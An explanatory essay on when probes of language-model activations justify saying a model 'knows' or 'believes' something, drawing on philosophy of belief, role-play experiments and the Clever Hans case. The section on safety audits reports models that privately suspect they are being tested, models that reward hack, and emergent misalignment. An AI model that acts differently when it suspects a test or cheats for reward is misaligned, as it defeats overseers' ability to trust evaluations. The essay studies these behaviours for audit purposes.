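# When does decoding a model's activations show that the model knows something?

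## Reading a model's activations, and what "the model knows" adds

A large language model is a program that continues text. In turning input into output, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who can run the model can record. Researchers use these recordings to train decoders, which turn activations into statements about the model that produced them, called the target model. A decoder may be a simple classifier or a second language model. Decoders can predict, often with high accuracy, whether a sentence in the model's input is true, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, or whether the model suspects it is being tested. Researchers often go on to say that the model "knows" or "believes" what the decoder found, but that inference needs more justification than it seems to.

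### From text to scores

The model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to show what a layer does. An operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "Orleans" gets information from the list for "New", and the list for "in" gets information from every word before it. A small neural network then transforms each token's list separately. An activation is the list the model computes at one layer for one token, and in real models it holds a thousand numbers or more.

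The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from only the last layer's activation for the last token, then converts the scores into probabilities. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability here and "banana" almost none. The model picks a likely token, appends it to the text and starts again. If the prompt asks for YES or NO, the answer depends on the scores of those two tokens.

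So anything that affects the next word has to reach that final activation. Earlier layers may also contain plenty of information that never does. Looking inside the model can reveal this information, but finding it in a layer doesn't show that it affects the next word.

### Building a probe

The simplest decoder is a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from activations. To build a truth probe, a researcher collects sentences with known labels, runs each through the target model, and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and takes the activation at the final token. It fits the probe on 70% of each dataset and tests it on the remaining 30%.

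The usual classifier is logistic regression. It gives every position in the activation *h* a weight, adds up the weighted numbers plus a constant *b*, and squashes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains a probe to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and penalizes large weights, a common way to keep a probe from fitting accidents of the training set. Another kind of probe needs no iterative fitting. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) averages the activations of each class, uses the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction, and puts the boundary halfway between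 them.

This version is easy to do by hand. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, x and y, and that four training sentences gave these values:

- "Paris is in France" (true): (3, 1)
- "Madrid is in Spain" (true): (5, 3)
- "Paris is in Spain" (false): (1, 3)
- "Madrid is in France" (false): (3, 3)

The true sentences average (4, 2) and the false ones (2, 3). The difference is (2, −1), so the probe's score for any sentence is 2x − y. The two averages score 6 and 1, which puts the boundary at 3.5. All four training sentences fall on the correct side, but that says little, since the probe was built from them. The test is on new sentences:

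| Held-out sentence | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy | true | (4, 1) | 7 |
| Oslo is in Norway | true | (3, 2) | 4 |
| Cairo is in Egypt | true | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Rome is in Norway | false | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Oslo is in Egypt | false | (2, 3) | 1 |
| Cairo is in Italy | false | (4, 3) | 5 |

With the boundary at 3.5, the probe gets four of six right. It misses the true sentence about Cairo and the false one. Most studies instead use the AUC, which doesn't depend on the boundary. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. There are nine such pairs here. "Rome is in Italy" beats all three false sentences, and the other two true sentences beat two each, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Adding 100 to every score would not change the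 AUC, but it would put every sentence on the "true" side of the old boundary.

A full-scale experiment shows why people find such results exciting. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small language model 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each problem's conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the rest were foils that differed from a valid conclusion by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. The researchers then trained a logistic-regression probe on problems from 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining structure, repeating this until each structure had been left out once. The probe distinguished valid conclusions from foils with an AUC of 0.964.

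Does the model know which conclusions follow? Its answers give no hint of it. The probe's score makes it tempting to say yes.

### From "present" to "known"

A good score can serve as evidence for any of five claims, each stronger than the last:

1. The information is present in the activations.
2. A simple decoder can extract it.
3. The model represents the property as such.
4. The model uses that representation.
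5. The model believes or knows the thing in question.

Saying that a property is present in an activation is a very weak claim. It means only that the two are statistically related, so that seeing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. The sentence "Paris is in France" already carries information about its own truth in this sense, since a reader could check it in an atlas, and an activation that preserves the sentence carries the same information.

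Information can be present where a simple decoder finds nothing. Suppose true sentences produced the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two numbers have the same sign exactly when the sentence is true, so the activations fully determine the label. Yet every weighted sum of the two numbers ranks these points with an AUC of exactly 0.5. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a framework for auditing what benchmarks measure, defines encoding as depending only on the activation and the property, and decodability as depending also on the family of decoders allowed and the error tolerated. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of the eye, where signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder could pick it out only after much further processing.

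Successful extraction does not show that the model represents the property as such, meaning that some internal state stands for truth itself and not for something that merely accompanies truth in the test set. In the toy example, the direction 2x − y might track whether a city and a country belong together. "Rome is not in Norway" would then score low although it is true, and "Rome is not in Italy" would score high although it is false. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar failure in their earlier re-examination of truth probes whose original test sentences contained no negations. The probes scored above 80% on common facts. When the researchers added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even if the probes had trained on some negated sentences first, so the probes had not found truth in general.

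A model may represent a quantity without using it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) examines a neural network that predicts the next state of a physical system. A linear probe recovers the system's energy from the network's activations almost perfectly. If the network relied on that quantity, changing it inside the network should change the prediction. But setting the decoded energy to other realistic values changed the one-step prediction no more than matched changes in a random direction did. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar finding in human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category from broad areas of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicted how people categorised what they saw.

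Finally, a model may use a representation, but not in the way it would use a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry". Suppose that pushing the model's internal state for this sentence towards "false" flips its answer to a true-or-false question about umbrellas, yet the model still recommends an umbrella for rainy weather. The state then affects the model's quiz answers but not its advice, and we would expect a belief to affect both. A separate literature covers what exactly a state has to do to count as a belief. Baker and colleagues note that for knowledge, philosophers generally also require the representation to be true and to have come about in the right way, for instance with justification. A model that picked up one correct fact from a page of invented ones might therefore believe that fact without knowing it.

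The 0.964 result on the logic problems shows that a simple decoder can extract validity from the activations, even for logical structures it had not seen. This is a solid result, but by itself it does not show whether any of the three stronger claims on this list is true.

### Decoded states in safety audits

Decoded states matter outside research because developers now act on them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a pre-deployment audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They used a verbalizer, a language model that describes activations in words, and reported cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". They also checked these cases with independent methods. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on a later model,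 Claude Mythos Preview, reports that about 29% of test transcripts had internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. This matters for safety because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

Demand for evidence of what models know is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted", and that newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down. Some published claims go further than their evidence. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) concludes from the success of linear probes that models internally represent evaluation awareness, and offers the method to auditing bodies. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability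 tools, concerns models that earn their reward by cheating on a task. The summary under the headline describes a clear internal signal that "accompanies" the cheating, which is a different claim from the headline's "know". Such a signal can be a very useful alarm whether or not the model knows anything.

Crediting a model with knowledge it lacks can do harm, and so can missing knowledge it has. If a decoder reacts to test-like wording in the prompt and auditors report that the model is suspicious, they may throw out sound test results, or the developer may spend effort training away a suspicion that was never there. Missing a real suspicion is probably worse. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well ten probes predicted when a specially prepared model would emit a marker of evaluation awareness. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 across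 four benchmarks, which means that, given one case with the marker and one without, it would rank them in the wrong order about a third of the time. An auditor who took a low reading from that probe as proof that the model suspected nothing would be making a serious mistake.

### Where a decoded answer can come from

When a decoder returns a correct answer, the target model, the test material, the researcher and the decoder itself may each have contributed to it, and usually more than one of them did.

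In the logic experiment, the differences between layers give some evidence of the model's contribution. The probe's AUC stayed at or below 0.60 through layer 4, then levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16. If single words had given the answer away, we would expect the probe to do better on the early layers. But subtler cues, which emerge only when the model combines several words, could produce the same rise.

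Test sentences can raise a probe's score when they contain clues to their own labels. Villuri and colleagues checked for this by removing the premises needed to judge whether a conclusion follows. A probe on the resulting activations still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. Much of the signal came from the candidate conclusions alone, because a false conclusion often sounds less plausible than a true one.

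Decoding results depend partly on researchers' choices about which prompts to contrast, which layer and token to read, and which results to emphasize. One of the ten probes for evaluation awareness scored 0.931 on a benchmark of hard reasoning problems but below chance on a collection of chat conversations. Its median score across all four benchmarks was 0.485. Testing it only on the reasoning problems would have made it seem like a near-perfect detector.

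Lastly, the decoder can compute the answer itself. In the example where no weighted sum could separate true sentences from false ones, a decoder that multiplies the two numbers always succeeds, because x times y is 1 for every true sentence and −1 for every false one. But the decoder does the multiplying, and its success is not evidence that the target model ever does.

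## What a state must do to count as a belief or as knowledge

To believe something is to take it to be true, whether or not it is. Knowledge requires that it be true. Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia believes it but does not know it, because the capital is Canberra.

### The researcher's knowledge and the model's opinion

This difference matters for truth probes because researchers supply the labels. Training fits a probe's output to what the researchers know about the world, without reference to what the model takes to be true. When the model has the facts right, what it takes to be true matches the label, so a probe could be tracking either. Researchers can distinguish the two only in cases where the model is mistaken.

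Suppose a model has false beliefs about ten of the hundred sentences in a test set. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would match the labels on only ninety. A probe that matched all hundred must have got the other ten answers some other way, perhaps from clues in the wording or from facts that the activations contain but the model never combined. A perfect score would therefore count against the claim that the probe reads beliefs. Training on labels makes this problem worse because it penalises the probe each time it correctly reports a false belief.

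The logic experiment has this difficulty. The model answered YES to every problem, while the probe distinguished valid conclusions from foils. The model may have had opinions about validity that did not affect its answers, or it may have had none and the probe worked out validity from other information in the activations. The researchers based the labels on their own understanding of logic, and the labels are consistent with both explanations.

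To learn from a model's mistakes, a researcher has to identify its false beliefs without relying on the probe, for example by planting them. Anthropic researchers gave a Llama model false facts, such as that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, and then asked it to estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Oven temperature affects how long an oven lasts, so a model that believed the false fact should apply it here. Models did use it in their reasoning if it was in their prompt or if they had trained on documents that took it for granted. A probe that reads beliefs should score the planted claim as true in such a model, even though the claim is labeled false.

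### Whether a text predictor can have beliefs

All this assumes that a model can have beliefs, which some sceptics deny on principle. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". On this view, a model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has picked the word that usually comes next and has no belief about France.

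Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected our ancestors for having offspring rather than true beliefs, but humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. Training adjusts a language model to predict text, and tracking the truth may help with that too. For instance, a model predicting the last line of a bank statement will do better if it calculates the balance.

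*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests ordinary language models on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates these probabilities, called its "belief state", with every symbol. The process is simple enough to calculate them, and linear probes recovered them from the models' activations. The researchers also checked whether the probes found more information than the models' next-symbol predictions would contain. In one process, the belief state and the next-symbol predictions are equivalent, and there the researchers found no extra information, as the theory requires. A belief state in this technical sense is very different from an ordinary belief, but the case illustrates how predicting a sequence well can involve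 tracking something that never appears in it.

The reply rebuts an argument against model beliefs but doesn't show that models have beliefs, since a model might still predict text through many separate word associations. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) treats whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, which seems right. Some sceptics worry instead that a system trained on text alone cannot refer to Paris at all. Herrmann and Levinstein set that question aside, and experiments with truth probes won't settle it.

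Part of the dispute is only about words. A commenter under the blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) points out that people described the moves of even trivial chess programs with phrases like "it seems to assume". Using such phrases doesn't commit anyone to a theory of mind. Stating in a safety audit that a model believed something is a stronger claim, because readers will use it to predict what the model does next.

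### Measuring belief from behaviour

With people, economists and decision theorists often measure beliefs through bets. If you offer someone a choice between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows, and she picks rain, she presumably thinks rain is likelier. To get a number out of her, they can use a scoring rule, a payment formula that rewards honest forecasts. Under the Brier score, someone who announces a probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. If her real degree of belief is *p*, she expects to earn

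p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)².

The last term costs her money unless x = p, so she does best by announcing her real degree of belief. If that is 0.7, announcing 0.7 earns her 79 cents on average, while announcing 1 earns her only 70.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that these methods fail for language models. A model can't receive the dollar, and might not care about money if it could. Without the payment, nothing rewards honesty, and the number the model announces is just more text. They also judged in 2024 that models' behaviour was too limited to reconstruct beliefs from, but newer evidence makes this less convincing.

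Some accounts of belief rely on behaviour and don't require a sentence-like record inside the head. Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On dispositional accounts, believing that it will rain consists in tendencies such as taking a coat and saying yes when asked whether it will rain. But Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that a system, such as a clock, can be perfectly predictable and have no beliefs. Assuming that the system has a belief must help to predict many different actions.

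Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they collected 16 answers, including stated probabilities, decisions and bets. They then assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16. For yes-or-no decisions they used the formula

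log[P / (1 − P)] = α + β · log[z / (1 − z)], with β > 0,

where *P* is the probability that the model chooses to act. The constants α and β depend on the question but not on the case. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes action more likely. The restriction is important, since with a flexible enough formula a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

The researchers estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did much worse.

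Bets turned out to be informative even though they were never settled. Smolin and Wilder offered a gain of *r* points if an event happened against a loss of one point if it didn't. Such a bet is worth taking when the event's probability exceeds 1/(r + 1), so with r = 4 the model should accept whenever the probability is above 20%. They also presented the same choice as an explicit threshold and as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Weaker models often required more confidence to bet, while the strongest switched at nearly the same point under all three descriptions.

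This answers only part of Herrmann and Levinstein's objection. Unpaid bets can reveal whether a model's answers are consistent, but they give it no motive to be honest. A model that consistently pretended to think an event unlikely would pass, and the method would attribute the pretended belief to it. Safety auditors worry about this kind of model, which is a good reason to look for beliefs inside it as well.

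### Four criteria for an inner state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion by degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

**Accuracy.** The decoded values should be mostly right on easy, settled questions, where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform well, and true beliefs do that best. Someone learning a stranger's language similarly assumes that the stranger is right about whether it is raining.

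A model could be trained entirely on the records of an invented world with its own geography and physics. One of its inner states might sort sentences by their truth in that world, handle negation correctly, work the same way on every subject and guide everything the model writes. That state would fail the accuracy criterion badly, even though it looks just like a set of false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise this problem and considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet ought to believe. They allow that reasonableness might be the better standard for models trained on special data.

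A state can also score well on accuracy by tracking something other than truth, because on settled questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to check online or having the approval of scientists. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, add that researchers may find only the concepts they already had in mind. They cite probes of a model that played the board game Othello, which gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares by colour or by whose turn it was.

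**Coherence.** A belief-like state should give the same value to sentences that mean the same thing, opposite values to a sentence and its negation, and sensible values to combinations. If it gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.9 to "Proust was a French author", the rules of probability require a value between 0.8 and 0.9 for the two joined by "and". A state that gave the combination 0.3 would fail, even if it were accurate on simple sentences about every subject and the model used it to produce its answers. We couldn't say what such a model believed about Paris and Proust, because the answer would depend on whether we asked about the two claims separately or together. Coherence can be tested without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the values for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

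People break these rules too, so Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make talk of belief fruitful, but they give no threshold. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in language models by its formal standard, and treats the departures as something to study. Friedman and Duede point out that some philosophers think human belief is fragmented, so that different situations bring out different beliefs in the same person. If that is right, a model whose decoded values clash from one context to another may have several sets of beliefs, even though the coherence criterion suggests it has a poor claim to any.

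**Uniformity** means that one decoding method should work across subjects. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the model recorded the truth of sentences only about cities in the first and the truth of all other sentences in the second. These records could be accurate and coherent, and the model could use them constantly, but a probe trained on sentences about cities would do no better than chance on sentences about plants.

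It is hard to see why poor uniformity should count against the model having beliefs. We wouldn't say that a person lacked beliefs because her brain stored geography and botany in different places. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity is a practical requirement, which they want because it would let researchers read beliefs on questions for which they have no labels. A better decoder might also find uniformity where a simple probe finds none. Friedman and Duede describe work that reads truth from two directions, one general and one that also depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. A decoder that combines them might succeed where a single direction fails. Poor uniformity is therefore better evidence about the decoder's limits than about whether the model has beliefs.

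**Use.** The model should use the state to compute its output, and use it as it would use a belief, because beliefs guide action. A state could track truth on every subject, follow every rule of logic, and be easy for a probe to decode, but still have no effect on the output because no later layer uses it.

It is easier to check whether a model uses a state that represents grammar than one that represents a belief. If researchers change the state for "People" from plural to singular, the model should start to prefer "is" over "are" as the next word. Beliefs have no fixed effect of this kind, because a model could use the same true belief to give a truthful answer or a deliberately false one, depending on its goal.

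Friedman and Duede's most serious objection is that a state could meet all four criteria and still be what philosophers call acceptance, rather than belief. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan everything on that basis, without believing it. Acceptance guides action, can concern any subject, has to be fairly coherent, and can happen to be accurate. Belief should respond to evidence, while acceptance also shifts with practical purposes, so to tell them apart we would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't make this distinction, and building a dataset that could would be a research project in itself.

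### Representation and the possibility of error

A state can represent something without being a belief, and the conditions for representation are less demanding. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes that a pattern of activations represents a linguistic property, such as grammatical number, if it carries information about the property, the model uses it in the right way for its task, and it could misrepresent the property. The first two conditions correspond to Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy and use conditions, but Harding's list has no counterpart to their coherence and uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the misrepresentation condition redundant for their purposes, since a state that records truth values can record a wrong one.

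In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a state is in error. Suppose a probe returns "true" for the false sentence "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon". The model may be mistaken, or the state may correctly represent something other than truth, such as how widely the sentence is repeated. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* explains that statistics alone can't decide between these, because a correlation contains no standard by which a state could be wrong. A model that repeats a popular myth may be doing very well by the standard of predicting text. The model's other behaviour can help decide. If it also advised an astronaut on the Moon to look out for the wall, a mistaken belief would be the better explanation.

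### An experimental test of the criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria. They used linear probes, with controls, on both the models' main activations and the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The results were especially encouraging for the attention heads.

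Large models did well on accuracy. Adding a probe's direction to the activations, known as steering, reliably changed the models' behaviour, which supports use. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across domains, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate across models. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it by using calibrated probes, whose probabilities should match how often they are right, and by testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on.

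They still speak of belief because they tie their conclusion to particular theories, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of, and on a minimal version a state can qualify without playing the whole role perfectly. Human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. But how much imperfect coherence matters depends heavily on the theory. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the philosopher Donald Davidson thought a system must be largely coherent to have any beliefs at all. A follower of Davidson would find the moderate result much more worrying.

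Steering that reliably changes behaviour meets the use criterion only in part, because it shows that the direction has effects, and an assumption the model accepts without believing would have effects too. The evidence for uniformity is also limited. Training on one subject might not produce a direction that works across domains, even if training on diverse data does, and researchers would need it to in order to read beliefs in unfamiliar domains.

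### Role-play

Language models often report what someone else believes. In an example from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue, although it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what color the cup is. A decoder that finds "blue" in the activations may therefore have found Anna's belief rather than the model's.

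When a model plays a character, it is less clear whether a belief belongs to the model or to the character. Wilder asks whether a language model is better thought of as one agent with beliefs of its own beneath its personas, or as a platform that can simulate many agents. Even without personas, the beliefs a model states can depend on the conversation so far. When Smolin and Wilder had models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the models had written first.

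A character's lines also resemble a sentence read aloud, which commits the speaker to nothing. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise this, using sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which sound absurd when said sincerely. Models accepted such sentences more often when the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet. The increase was 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 without. The models' reasoning suggested that they were applying a remembered rule about this paradox, so the result does not show that they track their own sincerity.

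Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a smaller Qwen model play 15 characters from the past, ten of them historical figures and five general types. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They matched these with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, a difference between the two sets can't come from whether they are true.

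Some models received only a prompt describing the character, or a series of biographical questions and answers. Others were trained on 300 answers in character. A deeper method, Open Character Training, started from a short description of the character's voice and outlook. It trained the model to prefer responses that fit the description, then trained the model on self-descriptions in character. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave in many unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment.

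A truth probe supplied the internal measurement, on a scale where 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 the average for true ones. For the behavioural tests, the researchers inserted a false claim into the conversation as the model's own words and then challenged it: "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The Llama results were as follows:

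| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned models were tested on different claims from the others. Their probe figure comes from falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people behind them, while the behavioural figures cover a wider set of claims, so the last row is only roughly comparable.

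The model trained on 300 answers gave its identity in character 98% of the time, but it usually abandoned the character's false beliefs under mild pressure, often while still speaking as the character. A general tendency to back down doesn't explain this, because 65% of the time the model defended claims that were true both in the character's time and now. This suggests that stating something fluently, even in the voice of a person who believes it, is poor evidence of belief.

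Open Character Training is harder to judge. Models trained this way defended their characters' errors about as firmly as the misaligned models defended theirs, but the probe score rose less than half as much. An interpretationist could reasonably say that the models had acquired the beliefs, but someone who required a truth probe to detect those beliefs would hesitate. The smaller rise may also be due to the probe's training data, which consisted of plain factual statements, unlike the sentences that express the characters' beliefs.

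Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track likelihood or coherence rather than belief, and their results give some reason for concern. Before the model was trained to play any character, the characters' false beliefs already scored about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods. Training on 300 answers raised that score only to 0.43. Intelligent people once found these errors convincing, so the probe may partly be responding to how plausible they sound.

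Two findings count against the simplest version of this explanation. A commenter on *How well do truth probes generalise* examined datasets of negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China". In these datasets, false statements tend to be more probable text than true ones, with a correlation between truth and likelihood of −0.63 in one dataset and −0.89 in another. A probe that tracked only likelihood would rank false statements above true ones, yet truth probes often still worked. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the direction separating what a character would endorse from what it would reject was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, so their probe was not simply detecting what the character would say.

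They then compared the two measurements statement by statement in the role-playing models. The models defended a statement about 7% of the time when its probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The relationship held for 14 of the 15 characters, but the average correlation was only 0.21, so the probe scores leave most of the variation in what the models would defend unexplained.

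## How animal psychology ruled out cueing and simpler explanations

A truth probe that does well on a test may be detecting how plausible a sentence sounds or how it is worded, rather than what the model takes to be true. Animal psychologists have dealt with similar doubts for over a century, because an animal can't explain how it reached an answer. Their most famous case is a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

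### Clever Hans

In 1904, crowds in Berlin came to see Hans, a horse who answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. He seemed able to add, read, spell, and work out the day of the week for a given date. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years and sincerely believed the horse could do these things. Others attributed Hans's answers to his sense of smell, hypnosis, or rays from the human brain.

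The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that he compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. If the horse, Hans, answered correctly when nobody else knew, he must have worked out the answer himself. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that no one could blame failures on Hans being tired or confused. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated the problem with both numbers known.

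| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Some of the exceptions turned out to fit the pattern. In a spelling test, Hans got only the letters A and S right, the only two whose positions on the letter board Pfungst knew. Hans also answered four of fourteen questions about dates correctly, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, knew those four answers. Pfungst concluded that nobody present at such a test should know the answer, even if they aren't asking the question.

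These trials showed that Hans depended on people, but not how. Pfungst found that Hans did just as well when nobody put the question to him, even silently, so the cue had to reach him while he was tapping. To test whether Hans saw the cue, Pfungst fitted him with large blinkers and sorted 102 trials by whether Hans still managed to see the questioner. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he didn't. In the other 11, nobody could tell whether he had. He wore the blinkers in all of these trials, so discomfort can't explain the difference in accuracy.

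In an earlier series with smaller blinkers, the result depended heavily on how unclear trials were counted. Hans kept straining to see around the blinkers, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. Von Osten counted these as trials in which Hans couldn't see, which meant that Hans got about 53% right without seeing anyone. That suggests he didn't need to see anyone to answer correctly. When Pfungst counted the unclear trials separately, the figure fell to 24%.

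Hans also answered accurately only when the questioner was within three and a half metres. Beyond that his accuracy dropped sharply, and past four and a half metres he got nothing right. Von Osten ran most of these 70 trials himself, thinking they tested the horse's hearing.

Pfungst eventually found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing it, and Pfungst had done it himself for some time before he noticed.

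He then produced the signals on purpose. If he bent over, Hans began tapping even when no one had asked a question. Lowering only his head worked in 29 of 30 trials. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. Leaning further forward made Hans tap faster, which explained why the horse always hurried through large numbers. Admirers had taken this habit as a sign of intelligence.

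In the laboratory, Pfungst played the part of the horse. He tapped while 25 people, one at a time, stood beside him and thought of a number. All but two made the same kind of involuntary jerk. Levers attached to four people's heads measured an average upward movement of one millimetre. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's movements were at most a fifth of a millimetre.

Hans's mistakes also showed that he was going in the direction his owner faced. When von Osten sent him to fetch a cloth of a particular colour from a row, Hans often brought the wrong one. In 73% of 63 errors, he brought the cloth next to the right one. If he had been mixing up colours, he would have confused similar colours wherever they lay.

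### Facilitated communication

Pfungst also had two people think of different numbers. When the psychologist Carl Stumpf concentrated on 5 and Pfungst on 8, Hans tapped 8. Hans tapped Pfungst's number in all ten of these trials, which showed that he was following Pfungst. Almost ninety years later, researchers used a similar design to find out who was writing messages attributed to disabled people.

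In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone with severe communication difficulties, often a person with autism, while that person points to letters. People who had never spoken appeared to write whole sentences this way. In 1993, Douglas Wheeler and colleagues showed pictures to 12 clients and their facilitators, with a screen to keep each person from seeing the other's picture. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) reports that the pairs never typed the name of the client's picture when the two pictures differed. According to the blog post *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, some answers described the facilitator's picture instead. The facilitators had believed firmly in the method, and the results devastated them.

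Researchers learn more by showing the facilitator a different picture from the client's than by showing the facilitator no picture. If the facilitator sees no picture and the pair fails, a defender of the method can say that the client was nervous or couldn't find the word. Neither would explain why the pair types the name of something only the facilitator has seen.

Saloviita and colleagues tested all 11 children who used facilitated communication in the schools of a Finnish city. The children gave correct answers in 81 of 100 responses when the facilitator knew the answer, and correct or partly correct answers in 3 of 190 when the facilitator didn't. In one task the child and the facilitator read different words, and the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of 72 answers. In another, the children saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit while their facilitators saw only the word "sleeps". Three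 pairs wrote that a girl was sleeping, and no pair mentioned a rabbit.

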